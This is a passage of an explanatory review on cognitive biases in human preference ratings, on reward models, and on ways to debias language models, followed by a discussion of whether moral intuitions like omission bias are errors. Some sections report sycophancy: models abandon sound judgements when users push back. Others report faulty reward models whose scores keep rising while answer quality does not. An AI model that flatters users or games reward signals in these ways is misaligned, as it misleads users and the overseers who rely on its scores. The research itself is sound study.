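Li and colleagues interpret disagreement in the same data as a sign that people have different values. For example, people with more experience of toxic behaviour online gave higher harm ratings. Models also predicted ratings better when they took account of the individual rater, which suggests that some of the disagreement is stable. However, raters' traits alone explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, compared with 27% for features of the requests. Stable disagreement also doesn't necessarily reflect different values, because experience of online abuse may teach people how harm happens or lead them to overestimate how common vivid dangers are.

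### Whether raters notice when their choice changes

In a psychology experiment, people chose between photographs of two faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs before asking them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with chatbot answers. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers. After four of the 20 comparisons, Wu presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected and asked why they had selected it. They noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people noticed none.

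One participant was asked why the Bible's Lucifer is called the morning star and chose an answer about the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

Most participants did not adopt the swapped answer so clearly. Only 21% of the explanations matched the answer on the screen, while 34.5% matched the answer the participant had originally chosen and 35.5% were too vague to match either. Some people may have remembered their choice without noticing the swap, or noticed it and decided not to complain. The page also showed only one answer, whereas professional rating software often keeps both visible.

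Asking raters to explain their choices is a common way to check that they have reasons, but it may be unreliable, because people can give plausible reasons for a choice they did not make. The 9% figure is not an error rate for real ratings, since companies do not secretly swap their raters' choices.

#### What reversed labels do to a reward model

In a separate experiment, Wu tested how wrong labels affect reward models. This experiment used HH-RLHF, a public set of about 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic, instead of data from the 50 participants. Wu reversed a random share of the labels, trained reward models on the result, and tested them on comparisons with unaltered labels. The table gives the results for the smaller of two models.

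| Labels reversed | Loss of accuracy | Verdicts that differ from those of a model trained on unaltered labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Accuracy fell slowly, but the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. The gap halved when Wu reversed about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

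The Boltzmann-rational formula helps to explain the difference between random errors and shared bias. If 75% of raters prefer an answer and a company reverses 30% of their labels at random, the recorded majority falls to 60%. The gap between the two answers' scores falls from 1.10 to 0.41, but the same answer stays ahead. The gap disappears only if the company reverses 50% of the labels. Below that rate, random errors shrink the gap without changing which answer is ahead, whereas the shared bias in the antibiotics example puts the wrong answer ahead.

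Errors in real ratings are unlikely to be spread so evenly, because people make more mistakes on difficult choices. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the closest scores, the smaller model's verdicts differed from the original ones in 40% of cases, twice as many as with random reversals.

Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. When half the labels were reversed, the chosen answers scored no better than random ones on a reward model trained on the original labels. Yet the faulty model, which had learned to favour longer answers, kept giving its choices higher scores as the number of answers grew, so a company that monitored only those scores would have thought the answers were improving. These models were small, and larger ones may tolerate more errors.

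### How a reward model can exaggerate a weak pattern

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether models overvalue five features of an answer: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they used a language model to create pairs of answers to 100 questions, with the answers in each pair differing mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

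The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, compared with about 50% expected by chance. They disagreed more often than chance on jargon and vagueness, and least often on lists, at about 15%.

To find out where these tendencies came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers used jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time; for lists, the figure was 65.5%. In the test pairs, where little else differed between the answers, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices, which means that people had a slight tendency to choose answers without the features, while the reward models tended to choose answers with them.

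This is evidence that a model can exaggerate a weak pattern in its data. Part of the reason may be that Bharadwaj and colleagues counted which answer scored higher, whatever the margin. A 54.4% preference for jargon corresponds to a gap of only 0.18 units. But a reward model that had learned this pattern exactly would score the answer with jargon 0.18 units higher whenever two answers were otherwise equal, so it would favour jargon in 100% of such pairs. A small gap has the same effect when a company shows users only the highest-scoring answer.

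The evidence linking these tendencies to the training data is correlational, and the reward models could have acquired some of them during pretraining. The majority human judgement is also an imperfect standard, since people can be impressed by the wrong things.

### Sycophancy

The agreeing draft about antibiotics is an example of sycophancy, the best-known error that researchers attribute to ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recount that Perez and colleagues documented it in 2022 and found that it tended to increase with model size. Sharma and colleagues later observed it in several commercial assistants. In existing ratings, they also found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI attributed lapses in behaviour to giving short-term preference signals too much weight in training.

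A rater may prefer the draft that agrees with the patient for several reasons. The rater may enjoy agreement, think it unkind to correct someone who is ill, or share the patient's belief about antibiotics. Giving raters a medical reference would help only in the last case.

Newer experiments show how readily models give in when a user disagrees with them. Wu had 15 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, choose the better of two answers. The user then replied that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the 13 models for which this test worked as planned, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%.

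The models had not just lost track of their choice. When the user calmly thanked them for choosing the answer they had rejected, nine of the 15 accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials. However, many of the comparisons were matters of taste, where deferring to the user can be reasonable. A model that reverses its judgement about which answer is better written might still reject the claim that antibiotics cure colds.

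The evidence that ratings cause sycophancy is more mixed. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the flattering answer about half the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often, so they had not learned to favour flattery more than people did. The three language models used as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. Their developers may have used ratings that favoured agreement more strongly, or later training may have amplified a small preference, as the analysis by Shapira and colleagues predicts.

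Companies increasingly use language models as judges because the models are cheaper than human raters. A company that switched to model judges to avoid human bias could end up rewarding flattery more than its raters would have.

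## Whether biases can be removed without losing anything else

A company that distrusts its raters could use a language model to pick out the ratings that probably reflect a bias, rather than to replace the raters. Horter and colleagues tested a method of this kind, which gives suspect ratings less influence on training. Other researchers have deleted suspect data, altered a model's internal activity or asked the model to avoid the bias. Any of these methods could also remove something worth keeping, such as useful information in the ratings, the model's general abilities or the raters' values.

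### Giving suspect ratings less weight

In the first step, a language model acts as a judge. It reads a question, two answers and a rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. A formula then converts D into a value of β, the parameter that measures how reliably choices follow values in the Boltzmann-rational model:

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

The logistic function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When D equals the threshold θ, β is 0.5, and k sets how sharply β falls as D rises. In their larger experiment, Horter and colleagues set θ to 0.40 and k to 30, so β is about 0.89 for a choice with a D of 0.33 and about 0.11 for one with a D of 0.47. A fairly small change in the judge's estimate can therefore move a rating from counting almost fully to hardly counting at all.

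Finally, the developers train a reward model with a separate β for each comparison, and use it to train the chatbot as usual.

The judge assesses the rater's choice as well as the question. If two raters answer the question about Linda differently, the one who picks the impossible answer gets a low β and the other gets a high one. Horter and colleagues also tried setting β by whether the question itself was likely to cause a bias, but this did no better than a fixed β.

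### How one rating can outweigh three

Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses a sound answer. Let d be the score of the sound answer minus the score of the biased one. Training looks for the d that makes this total as small as possible:

loss = 3 ln(1 + exp(β₁d)) + ln(1 + exp(−β₂d))

Here β₁ applies to the three biased choices and β₂ to the sound one. If both are 1, the best d is about −1.10, so the biased answer leads, as in the antibiotics case. If both are 0.5, the best d is about −2.20. Changing a β that all four ratings share affects only the size of the gap, not which answer is ahead. This is why judging only the question did not help.

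Now suppose the judge gives the biased choices a β of 0.1 and the sound choice a β of 0.9. The loss is smallest when the pull from each side is equal:

3 × 0.1 × logistic(0.1d) = 0.9 × logistic(−0.9d)

The solution is a d of about 1.68, so the sound answer now leads even though three in four raters rejected it.

Which answer ends up scoring higher depends on the direction training pushes when the two scores are equal. At that point, d = 0 and both logistic terms are one half, so the three biased choices push one way in proportion to 3β₁ and the sound choice pushes the other way in proportion to β₂. The sound answer therefore scores higher whenever 3β₁ is less than β₂. With β₁ = 0.1 and β₂ = 0.9, one sound choice outweighs up to eight biased ones and ties with nine.

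This works well if one answer really is better. In the surgery case, however, the framing effect produced a three-to-one split between drafts that were worth the same to raters. Under the weights above, the draft with the mortality figure would lead by 1.68 units, so the method would replace one error with a larger one in the opposite direction. It would score the drafts equally only if β₂ were exactly three times β₁.

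### What the experiments found

Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions. One was BRU, a set of 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases, which its creators developed with a psychologist and a medical data expert. The other was the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, without its tests of social stereotyping, which left about 29,000 questions on 29 biases.

The researchers limited the answers to each question to two, one sound and one biased. They created the labels themselves, without human raters, and marked the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the sound one. They then trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, on these labels and measured how often it gave the sound answer to new questions.

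| Questions | Before training | Trained with a fixed β | Trained with an adjusted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malberg and colleagues' benchmark | 42.4% | About 1.7% | 67.6% |
| BRU | About 41% | 9–10% | 49.2% |

The model learned the majority's errors almost completely when β was fixed, but when β was adjusted it did better than before training, even though most of its training labels were wrong. The 8.3-point improvement on BRU was not statistically significant, because only 21 questions were left for testing.

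The method also helped at other levels of bias. When biased and sound labels were equally common, accuracy on the larger benchmark was 82.7%, compared with 47.9% for a fixed β. With five biased labels for every sound one, accuracy was 53.5%, compared with 1.8% for a fixed β. A second model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% before training to 60.0% after.

Some of what the model learned from training on BRU carried over to new material. It gave the sound answer to 44.3% of anchoring questions from the other benchmark, up from 37.7% before that training.

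To check for side effects, Horter and colleagues gave the model trained on the larger benchmark a test called TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common falsehoods. Its score fell by 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. This is reassuring, but TruthfulQA does not show whether a model trained to choose between "A" and "B" can still write clearly, give good advice or comfort a worried patient.

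#### When the judge is wrong

The method depends heavily on the judge. On the larger benchmark, the judge, a small version of Mistral, identified the more biased answer 82.2% of the time. For the 21 biases where it was right more than 85% of the time, the method raised accuracy by over 80 points compared with a fixed β. For the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point.

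Horter and colleagues note that a poor judge did not make performance worse. But the model with a fixed β gave the sound answer less than 2% of the time, so it had little room to get worse. The model before training is a fairer comparison. For those four biases, the company would probably have done better not to train on the ratings at all.

They also added random errors to the judge's scores and recalculated β. Even when the judge's accuracy fell to 57%, correct adjustments helped more on average than wrong ones hurt. However, they did not retrain the model with these noisier weights. A small average benefit may not overcome a three-to-one majority, which requires β to be at least three times as high for the sound choice.

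### Who decides which answer is sound

The results do not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the judge and the answer key supply the normative assumptions that behaviour cannot. The judge's scores reflect assumptions about what a bias looks like, and the answer key defines which answer is sound. Horter and colleagues also used the answer key to set up the method for the larger benchmark, choosing k and θ to separate sound choices from biased ones as well as possible. They used 20 labelled examples of each bias to check whether the judge tended to get that bias backwards, and reversed its scores if it did.

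Few people would object to the answer key for the question about Linda. The larger benchmark also covers framing and loss aversion, where Horter and colleagues counted the option with the lowest bias score as sound. A low score means that the biasing element did not change the answer. But a choice that changes with its context is not always a mistake, as Infante and colleagues argue about mugs and desserts.

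Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences may be paternalistic. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational, but Gigerenzer disputes several of those experiments.

Even a judge with the right standard would know too little about individual raters to tell errors from values. In the surgery case, a rater who misread the survival wording and one who preferred it because it was gentler make the same choice, so both ratings get the same β. If that β is low, training discards most of the second rater's preference for gentleness along with the first rater's error.

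### Deleting suspect data or correcting for it

A simpler method is to delete every suspect rating, which amounts to setting β₁ to zero in the formula above. The three biased choices then have no influence, and the sound answer's lead can keep growing until developers stop training. Horter and colleagues did not test deletion, so their results do not show whether reducing a rating's weight is better than removing it.

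*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared deletion with correction, although for formatting rather than a cognitive bias. The researchers started with 71,600 comparisons and added misleading ones, which made up about 2% of the total. In these, an answer was wrongly labelled as better because it was in bold type or set out as a list. A reward model trained on the mixture preferred bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time.

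Their method of correction keeps the misleading examples but trains the reward model to ignore formatting. It relies on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Training aims to make this quantity as large as possible:

I(predicted preference; answers) − λ × I(predicted preference; formatting)

The first term rewards the model for basing its predictions on the answers. The second penalises it if its predictions reveal which answer had the special formatting, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Since neither quantity is easy to calculate, a small second network predicts the formatting from the reward model's internal state, and the reward model learns to make the formatting harder to predict.

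Both methods removed the preference for formatting, but they had different effects on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The table shows how often each model preferred the formatted answer (ideally 50%) and its scores on four parts of RewardBench.

| Measure | No change | Deletion | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for bold | 89.0% | 49.0% | 51.2% |
| Preference for lists | 92.5% | 52.5% | 52.0% |
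| RewardBench, first part | 98.3 | 92.2 | 93.0 |
| RewardBench, second part | 71.4 | 64.4 | 80.1 |
| RewardBench, third part | 83.1 | 75.5 | 89.6 |
| RewardBench, fourth part | 85.1 | 81.4 | 92.2 |

Deletion lowered all four scores by 3.7 to 7.6 points. Correction raised three of them but lowered the first by 5.3 points.

Deletion does a surprising amount of harm, given that the added examples contained almost nothing worth learning. Each one paired a formatted answer with a copy that had the same content. The filter may also have removed genuine comparisons in which formatting happened to differ, or the result may vary from one training run to the next. Li and colleagues attribute the harm to the loss of information that the model needed, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

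Real ratings often contain both a bias and useful information. A rater might choose the draft that agrees with a patient about antibiotics partly because it also explains when to see a doctor. Deleting that rating would remove the bias towards agreement, but also the evidence that the rater valued the explanation.

#### Effects on other abilities and other biases

Li and colleagues also corrected a bias towards long answers in reward models. A chatbot trained with the corrected model wrote shorter answers and averaged 66.2 on nine tests of ability, compared with 62.8 for the baseline. However, its score on one of them, a reading test, was lower than the baseline's, at 62.0 compared with 66.5.

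Correcting several biases together can reduce the benefit for each. To imitate sycophancy, Li and colleagues added the words "Yes, you are right" to some answers in the training data, mostly to preferred ones. They then tested whether reward models could still recognise the better answer when the worse one began with those words. Accuracy was 82.6% without correction and 88.6% with a correction for sycophancy alone. When they corrected for length as well, accuracy fell to 84.4%, although the reward model did better on a broader test.

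This method also requires the developer to decide in advance which feature should not matter. A numbered list may be decoration in a poem but helpful in instructions for taking medicine. A reward model that has learned to ignore lists may treat both lists the same way.

### Altering a model's internal activity

Developers can also try to suppress a bias after training. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B in *CogBias*. They studied four groups of biases, which concern judgement, the way information is presented, social stereotypes and habits of response, such as picking the first option. For one group, they used a benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, a separate work that Horter and colleagues refer to by the same name, "CogBias".

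As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Huang and colleagues recorded the activations for prompts that described a mental shortcut as reliable and for similar prompts that described it as unreliable. The average difference between the two gave them a direction, v. While the model answered questions, they subtracted some of this direction from its activations, h:

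new h = h − αv

The number α sets the strength of the change. This technique is called activation steering, and it leaves the trained model itself unaltered.

Huang and colleagues report that steering reduced bias scores by 26–32%, but the large reductions in Llama's bias required a steering strength (α) between 1.6 and 3.0. They tested Llama's other abilities at an α of 0.1, which reduced bias by only 5–9%. At that strength, Llama lost less than one percentage point on average across 25 tests. The tests therefore don't show whether Llama would keep its other abilities under the stronger steering.

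Stronger steering may have badly damaged the model. In a preliminary test, accuracy on simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, fell from 100% to 6.7% at an α of 0.5 and to zero at 1.0 and above. A model this damaged might show less bias only because it no longer answers sensibly.

Qwen needed stronger steering than Llama for two groups of biases, and that steering lowered its average score on tests of ability by 19.0 points for judgement biases and by 10.8 points for biases from how information is presented. Its score on one set of medical questions fell by 50.5 points. For the other two groups, where an α of 0.1 was enough, its average score fell by about one point or less.

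It is also doubtful that the directions represented the biases. Huang and colleagues repeated the steering with 100 random directions, and the bias scores fell by about as much. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and the random directions did slightly better in three cases. Directions found for one group of biases also worked about as well on the others. The researchers still think the directions capture something relevant, because their average effect was slightly larger than that of the random ones. But the results fit at least as well with another explanation they consider, that any sufficiently large disturbance reduces the bias score.

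### Asking a model to avoid a bias

Changing the prompt takes fewer resources than changing the model, and it cannot damage the trained model. *The Bias is in the Details* reports that the models it tested gave biased answers between 17.8% and 57.3% of the time on average. More detailed prompts increased their resistance to bias by up to 14.9% in most cases.

A prompt can still make answers worse. Huang and colleagues told three models to think carefully, rely on objective facts and evaluate all the options fairly. Average accuracy for judgement biases fell by 4.4 percentage points, but the effect varied widely. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 24.3% on questions about framing and fell from 42.8% to 21.8% on questions about hyperbolic discounting. Huang and colleagues suggest that the instruction interfered with rules of thumb that had been working well.

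Another explanation is that the instruction changed the answers for reasons unrelated to bias. In these tests, an answer counted as accurate if it matched the model's answer without the biasing element. If only one of the two versions contained the instruction, any other effect it had on the answers would also lower the score.

The prompt seemed to work best against the tendency to pick the first option, where a measure of independence from position rose by 40.5 points. But in Huang and colleagues' example, the version with the instruction also shuffled the options. If a model chose an option for its content, shuffling would move that option away from first place, so the instruction may account for only part of the increase.

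#### Asking whether the answer could be wrong

Psychologists have found that people often make better judgements after considering why they might be mistaken. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, applied this to language models by asking them the title's question after each answer. In one demonstration, ChatGPT-4o first described it as an established finding that people struggle to choose when they have many options (the "too much choice" effect). When asked if it could be wrong, it added that the evidence was disputed. A review of 50 experiments had found an average effect of almost zero.

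With a moral dilemma, the model answered Hills's first follow-up question with a list of familiar biases that did not include omission bias. It mentioned omission bias only after Hills repeated the question. A user who did not already know what to look for might have stopped asking before then.

These demonstrations begin with flawed or incomplete answers, so they do not measure how often the same question would lead a model to abandon a correct one. That is a risk, given how readily the models Wu tested gave in to users. Naming a bias is also different from correcting it, as Wang and Redelmeier found.

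### Changing what a model learns first

Prompts and steering leave the source of a bias in place. Itzhak and colleagues suggest intervening during pretraining, which might address it, but they did not test a way of doing so. Huang and colleagues list making models aware of biases during training as future work.

Developers could remove biased writing from the training text, but this could defeat other methods of correcting bias. Horter and colleagues expect a judge to recognise biases because its training text contains the relevant knowledge. Armstrong's proposal to get normative assumptions from a language model depends on the same knowledge. A model trained only on careful reasoning might have few biases but still misunderstand the people it serves.

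Developers could instead keep the biased text and add explanations of the errors in it. This would preserve the knowledge, but also the risk of exploitation that Gorman and Armstrong describe. Someone would also have to decide which passages contain errors, in a body of text far larger than any set of ratings.

### Moral judgements before and after

Huang and colleagues used 25 tests to look for side effects, none of which is devoted to moral judgement. A company could therefore reduce a bias, find no loss of ability and fail to notice that the model's moral advice had changed.

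In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) measured moral judgements with and without prompts meant to reduce omission bias. They tested no other method of reducing it, and they state that no earlier work had tried to reduce this bias in language models. A limited search of the literature found no similar study of models whose training had been corrected for a bias.

Each of their 218 scenarios comes in two versions. In one example, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for an instruction to kill it, and the model chooses whether to give one. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model chooses whether to intervene, so there are four possible pairs of answers.

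| Tell the friend to go ahead? | Stop the friend? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Consistently favours killing the deer |
| No | Yes | Consistently opposes killing the deer |
| No | No | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Action bias |

Without any special prompt, the eight models showed omission bias in about 30% of scenarios on average. The rate ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma-3-12B. Within the same family, larger models showed less omission bias. These rates are higher than they would be for moral questions in general, because Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which simulated supporters of different ethical theories disagreed. In random samples from the full set of 657 scenarios, the average was about 17%.

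A model can have little omission bias and still be inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of omission bias but showed action bias in 22.7% of scenarios, so its answers were consistent in only 71.0%. Qwen3.5-27B had more omission bias, at 16.5%, but almost no action bias, and its answers were consistent in 82.1%.

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt. Those that encouraged models to consider moral principles before answering "yes" or "no" reduced omission bias and made answers more consistent. But less omission bias sometimes came with more action bias, so the prompt had partly replaced a tendency to do nothing with a tendency to intervene. A developer who measured only omission bias would have missed the increase in action bias.

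A model's values could change without affecting any of the three rates. Suppose a model consistently favours killing the deer before the new prompt and consistently opposes it afterwards. Its moral judgement has reversed, but the rates would stay the same because both patterns count as consistent. To detect the reversal, researchers would need to compare which outcome the model favoured in each scenario before and after the change.

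## Which moral intuitions are biases

In Lee and colleagues' test, a model shows omission bias if it will neither order an injured deer's death nor prevent it. These answers conflict only if ordering a death is morally the same as allowing one. Many people think it is not, so a developer who trains a model not to answer this way takes a side in a moral dispute. The same problem arises for other moral intuitions, which are moral judgements that people make without inferring them from anything else.

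### Three kinds of supposed error

Some judgements are mistaken about questions that have an agreed right answer. In the conjunction fallacy, people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the gambler's fallacy, people expect black after five reds in a row on a fair roulette wheel, although earlier spins do not affect the next one. Errors like this can distort moral judgements. For example, an asylum officer who has just approved five applicants might feel that it is time to refuse one, and correcting the officer requires no view about who deserves asylum.

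Other judgements depend on wording or order. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, cites a study of the trolley problem in which people were more willing to pull the lever when the researchers described this as saving five workmen than when they described it as killing one. If the two descriptions are morally equivalent, anyone whose answer changes between them must be wrong in one case. As with the surgery wordings, the inconsistency does not show which.

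The hardest cases are patterns of judgement that a person could follow consistently and defend. Calling one of these a bias requires a moral premise that other people may reject. Omission bias is one of at least six such cases.

Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is already in place. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) reports a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply. In each group, about 60% preferred their existing combination of price and reliability, and fewer than 6% preferred the other group's. Habit may explain much of this, but a household that already owns a generator has less reason to pay for a more reliable supply.

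Whether loss aversion is a bias is disputed for a similar reason. In another experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and about 90% declined to swap. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may have become attached to what they had, which need not be irrational.

People who are insensitive to numbers respond to a large harm much as they would to a small one, for example by offering the same amount of money to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. This is an error if the donor wants to save as many birds as possible, but not if she only wants to show support for conservation.

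People also favour those close to them. Demaree-Cotton describes an experiment about a man who lies to a buyer about a defect in the car he is selling. When participants read the version with a stranger first, 88% rated the lie as worse if the buyer was a friend. When they read the version with the friend first, 66% did. The order changed some judgements, but most people favoured the friend either way. Whether the majority was biased depends on whether friendship creates special duties.

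Retribution is punishing wrongdoers because they deserve to suffer, even if this prevents no further harm. The idea that people should get what they deserve also forbids punishing an innocent person to deter others, though critics may see only a desire for revenge in it.

### The vaccination problem

Psychologists often illustrate omission bias with a problem from *Reluctance to vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990). A flu kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents it completely, but its side effects kill some children, not necessarily those the flu would have killed. Ritov and Baron asked 53 students for the highest vaccine death rate the government should tolerate in a compulsory programme.

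If only the number of deaths matters, the government should accept up to 9 deaths in 10,000, because the programme would still save one child. Only 9% of the students gave an answer that high, while 57% chose a figure from 1 to 8 and 23% would tolerate no deaths from the vaccine.

In a second experiment, students decided whether to vaccinate an imagined child of their own. On average, they would accept a vaccine that killed at most about 5.5 in 10,000 children. A parent with that limit would refuse a vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000, and so leave the child with a 10 in 10,000 risk of dying from the disease.

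The gap was much larger when students could write any number. On average, they said the flu would have to kill more than 2,584 in 100,000 children before they would accept a vaccine that killed 10. However, a few extreme answers could have greatly raised this average.

The first experiment may also show insensitivity to numbers. When Ritov and Baron raised the price of the vaccine from $2 to $10 per child, 46 of the 53 students were just as willing to vaccinate. These students may have ignored the price, or refused to weigh money against a child's life. They may also have thought the vaccine was still cheap, since even if it saved only one child in 10,000, each life saved would cost $100,000.

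### Doing and allowing harm

Ritov and Baron argue that people who refuse the vaccine are applying a sensible rule to a case it doesn't fit. Harmful actions usually reveal more about a person than harmful omissions do, because they take more effort and are less likely to result from ignorance. In the vaccination problem, however, the parent knows both risks and wants the child to live. When someone must choose between killing 5 people and letting 10 die, and chance determines who they are, everyone at risk is twice as likely to die if the decision-maker does nothing. They would therefore all want the decision-maker to act.

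Philosophers who defend a moral difference between doing and allowing harm have an answer to part of this. Philippa Foot compared two rescues. In one, rescuers hurry to save five people from drowning and have to leave another person to die elsewhere. In the other, they can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. Five people live and one dies in both cases, and the rescuers have the same aim and knowledge. Yet most people think the rescuers may leave the one person behind but may not drive over him. Warren Quinn explains this by arguing that a person's life would hardly be his own if others were allowed to take it whenever that produced a better overall outcome.

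Ritov and Baron reply that such arguments rely on the very intuitions about cases that are in question. But their own argument also has a moral premise, that people should choose whatever gives everyone the best odds.

That premise is more convincing for vaccines than for Foot's rescue. A vaccinated child bears the vaccine's risk but also gets its protection, while the man on the road gains nothing. A parent can therefore accept the distinction between doing and allowing harm and still vaccinate her child, so refusing the vaccine may be an error even though the distinction is not.

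A compulsory programme is harder to justify in this way, because some children would die from a vaccine their parents had not agreed to. But students' answers did not differ significantly according to whether they were considering a law or a decision about their own child.

A bias inventory can easily hide this dispute. In one such inventory, the entry *Omission bias* uses a version of the problem in which the flu kills 10% of people and the vaccine kills 5%. It describes omission bias as avoiding an action that carries some risk but would prevent a larger one. A developer who used the entry as an answer key would treat every refusal as an error, whatever the reason for it.

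Researchers also disagree about whether the bias explains why real parents refuse vaccines. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute that the studies show an omission bias. Asch, Baron and colleagues, in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, surveyed subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Those who refused it were more likely to believe that vaccinating was more dangerous than not vaccinating. Researchers can check that belief against medical evidence without settling any moral question.

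### Whether the judgement survives redescription

One test for a bias is to describe the same choice in different words and see whether the person's judgement changes. Ritov and Baron's second experiment included several versions of the vaccination problem.

| Version of the problem | Average death rate accepted for one's own child, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Side effects kill some children | 5.5 |
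| The vaccine itself gives some children a fatal flu | 5.2 |
| The vaccine has no side effects but sometimes fails to prevent the flu | 7.1 |
| Only 100 in 10,000 children are susceptible to the side effects, but no test can identify them | 4.4 |
| The same, with the explanation that a chemical in the body makes them susceptible | 3.2 |

The last two versions give good evidence of error because students became more reluctant when given extra information that should make no difference. The parent cannot find out whether the child is susceptible, and the question still asks about the overall death rate.

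The version in which the vaccine sometimes fails is harder to interpret. A vaccinated child has the same chance of dying as in the original problem, so Ritov and Baron regard students' greater willingness to vaccinate as a sign of bias. A defender of the distinction between doing and allowing harm would reply that this is a different choice, because the vaccine no longer kills anyone. To use the test, researchers must decide which descriptions are equivalent, and here that decision would settle whether the students were biased.

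A parent who tolerated no deaths in any version would also pass the test, even if refusing the vaccine was a mistake every time.

#### How often framing changes moral judgements

Demaree-Cotton used published experiments to estimate how often people's moral judgements depend on framing. If 88% of people make a judgement in one condition and 66% make it in another, she infers that the frame determined the judgement of 22% of people and did not affect the other 78%. Across 30 statistically significant effects, mostly order effects, about 80% of judgements were unaffected on average. She suggests that moral intuitions may be reliable enough for people to trust unless they have a reason not to.

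Her method gives only the minimum share of people whose judgement depends on the wording, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Suppose that 60% approve of an action under one wording and 40% under another. The share could be as low as 20%. It could also be everyone, if 60% approve only under the first wording and the other 40% only under the second.

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, likewise object that a difference between two groups does not measure how likely a frame is to determine a given person's judgement. Their meta-analysis of positive and negative wordings, such as lives saved and lives lost, covered 109 articles and 49,564 participants. In studies that showed each wording to a different group, the average difference was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for unpublished studies with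 weaker results.

If people are evenly divided on a question, an effect of 0.50 means that roughly 60% approve under one wording and 40% under the other, while an effect of 0.22 means roughly 55% and 45%. The meta-analysis therefore did not find a larger average effect than Demaree-Cotton did. McDonald and colleagues conclude that moral intuitions are less reliable than she suggests, but their conclusion depends mainly on what one infers about individuals from the average and how much error one accepts.

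The meta-analysis also relies heavily on a single scenario. The disease problem and its variants supplied about 85% of the results that McDonald and colleagues compared by scenario. In this problem, 600 people are expected to die. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone. In the original experiment, 72% chose the certain option when it read "200 people will be saved", but only 22% did when it read "400 people will die". Some critics think the two wordings convey different information. For example, a reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be saved.

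Showing both frames to the same people reveals individual changes that would cancel out in a group average. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgements are unreliable. A frame may also change the strength of an intuition without reversing the person's verdict. According to *Reliable but not home free?* (2016), this is a problem even if the intuition itself is fairly stable.

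Some intuitions seem more stable than others. In one experiment that Demaree-Cotton reviewed, 32% or 68% of people thought it wrong to divert the trolley, depending on the order of the scenarios. The share who thought it wrong to push a man in front of the trolley hardly changed, at 76% and 80%. In *Intuitions about moral relevance*, Dabbagh discusses a study in which framing did not affect people's intuitions about which features of a situation matter morally, although many participants disagreed about which ones do.

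### Whether the person endorses it on reflection

A second test is whether people still endorse the judgement after thinking it through, as in the search for reflective equilibrium. In a pilot study, Ritov and Baron asked students why they had refused the vaccine. One wrote of feeling more responsible for a child killed by the vaccine than for one killed by the flu, adding "sounds strange, I know". The student kept the judgement despite noticing that it was odd.

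Ritov and Baron answer that refusing the vaccine to avoid guilt is selfish, because the decision-maker feels the guilt while the child bears the risk. That argument might persuade many parents, but the test requires showing students the argument and asking them again, which the experiments did not do.

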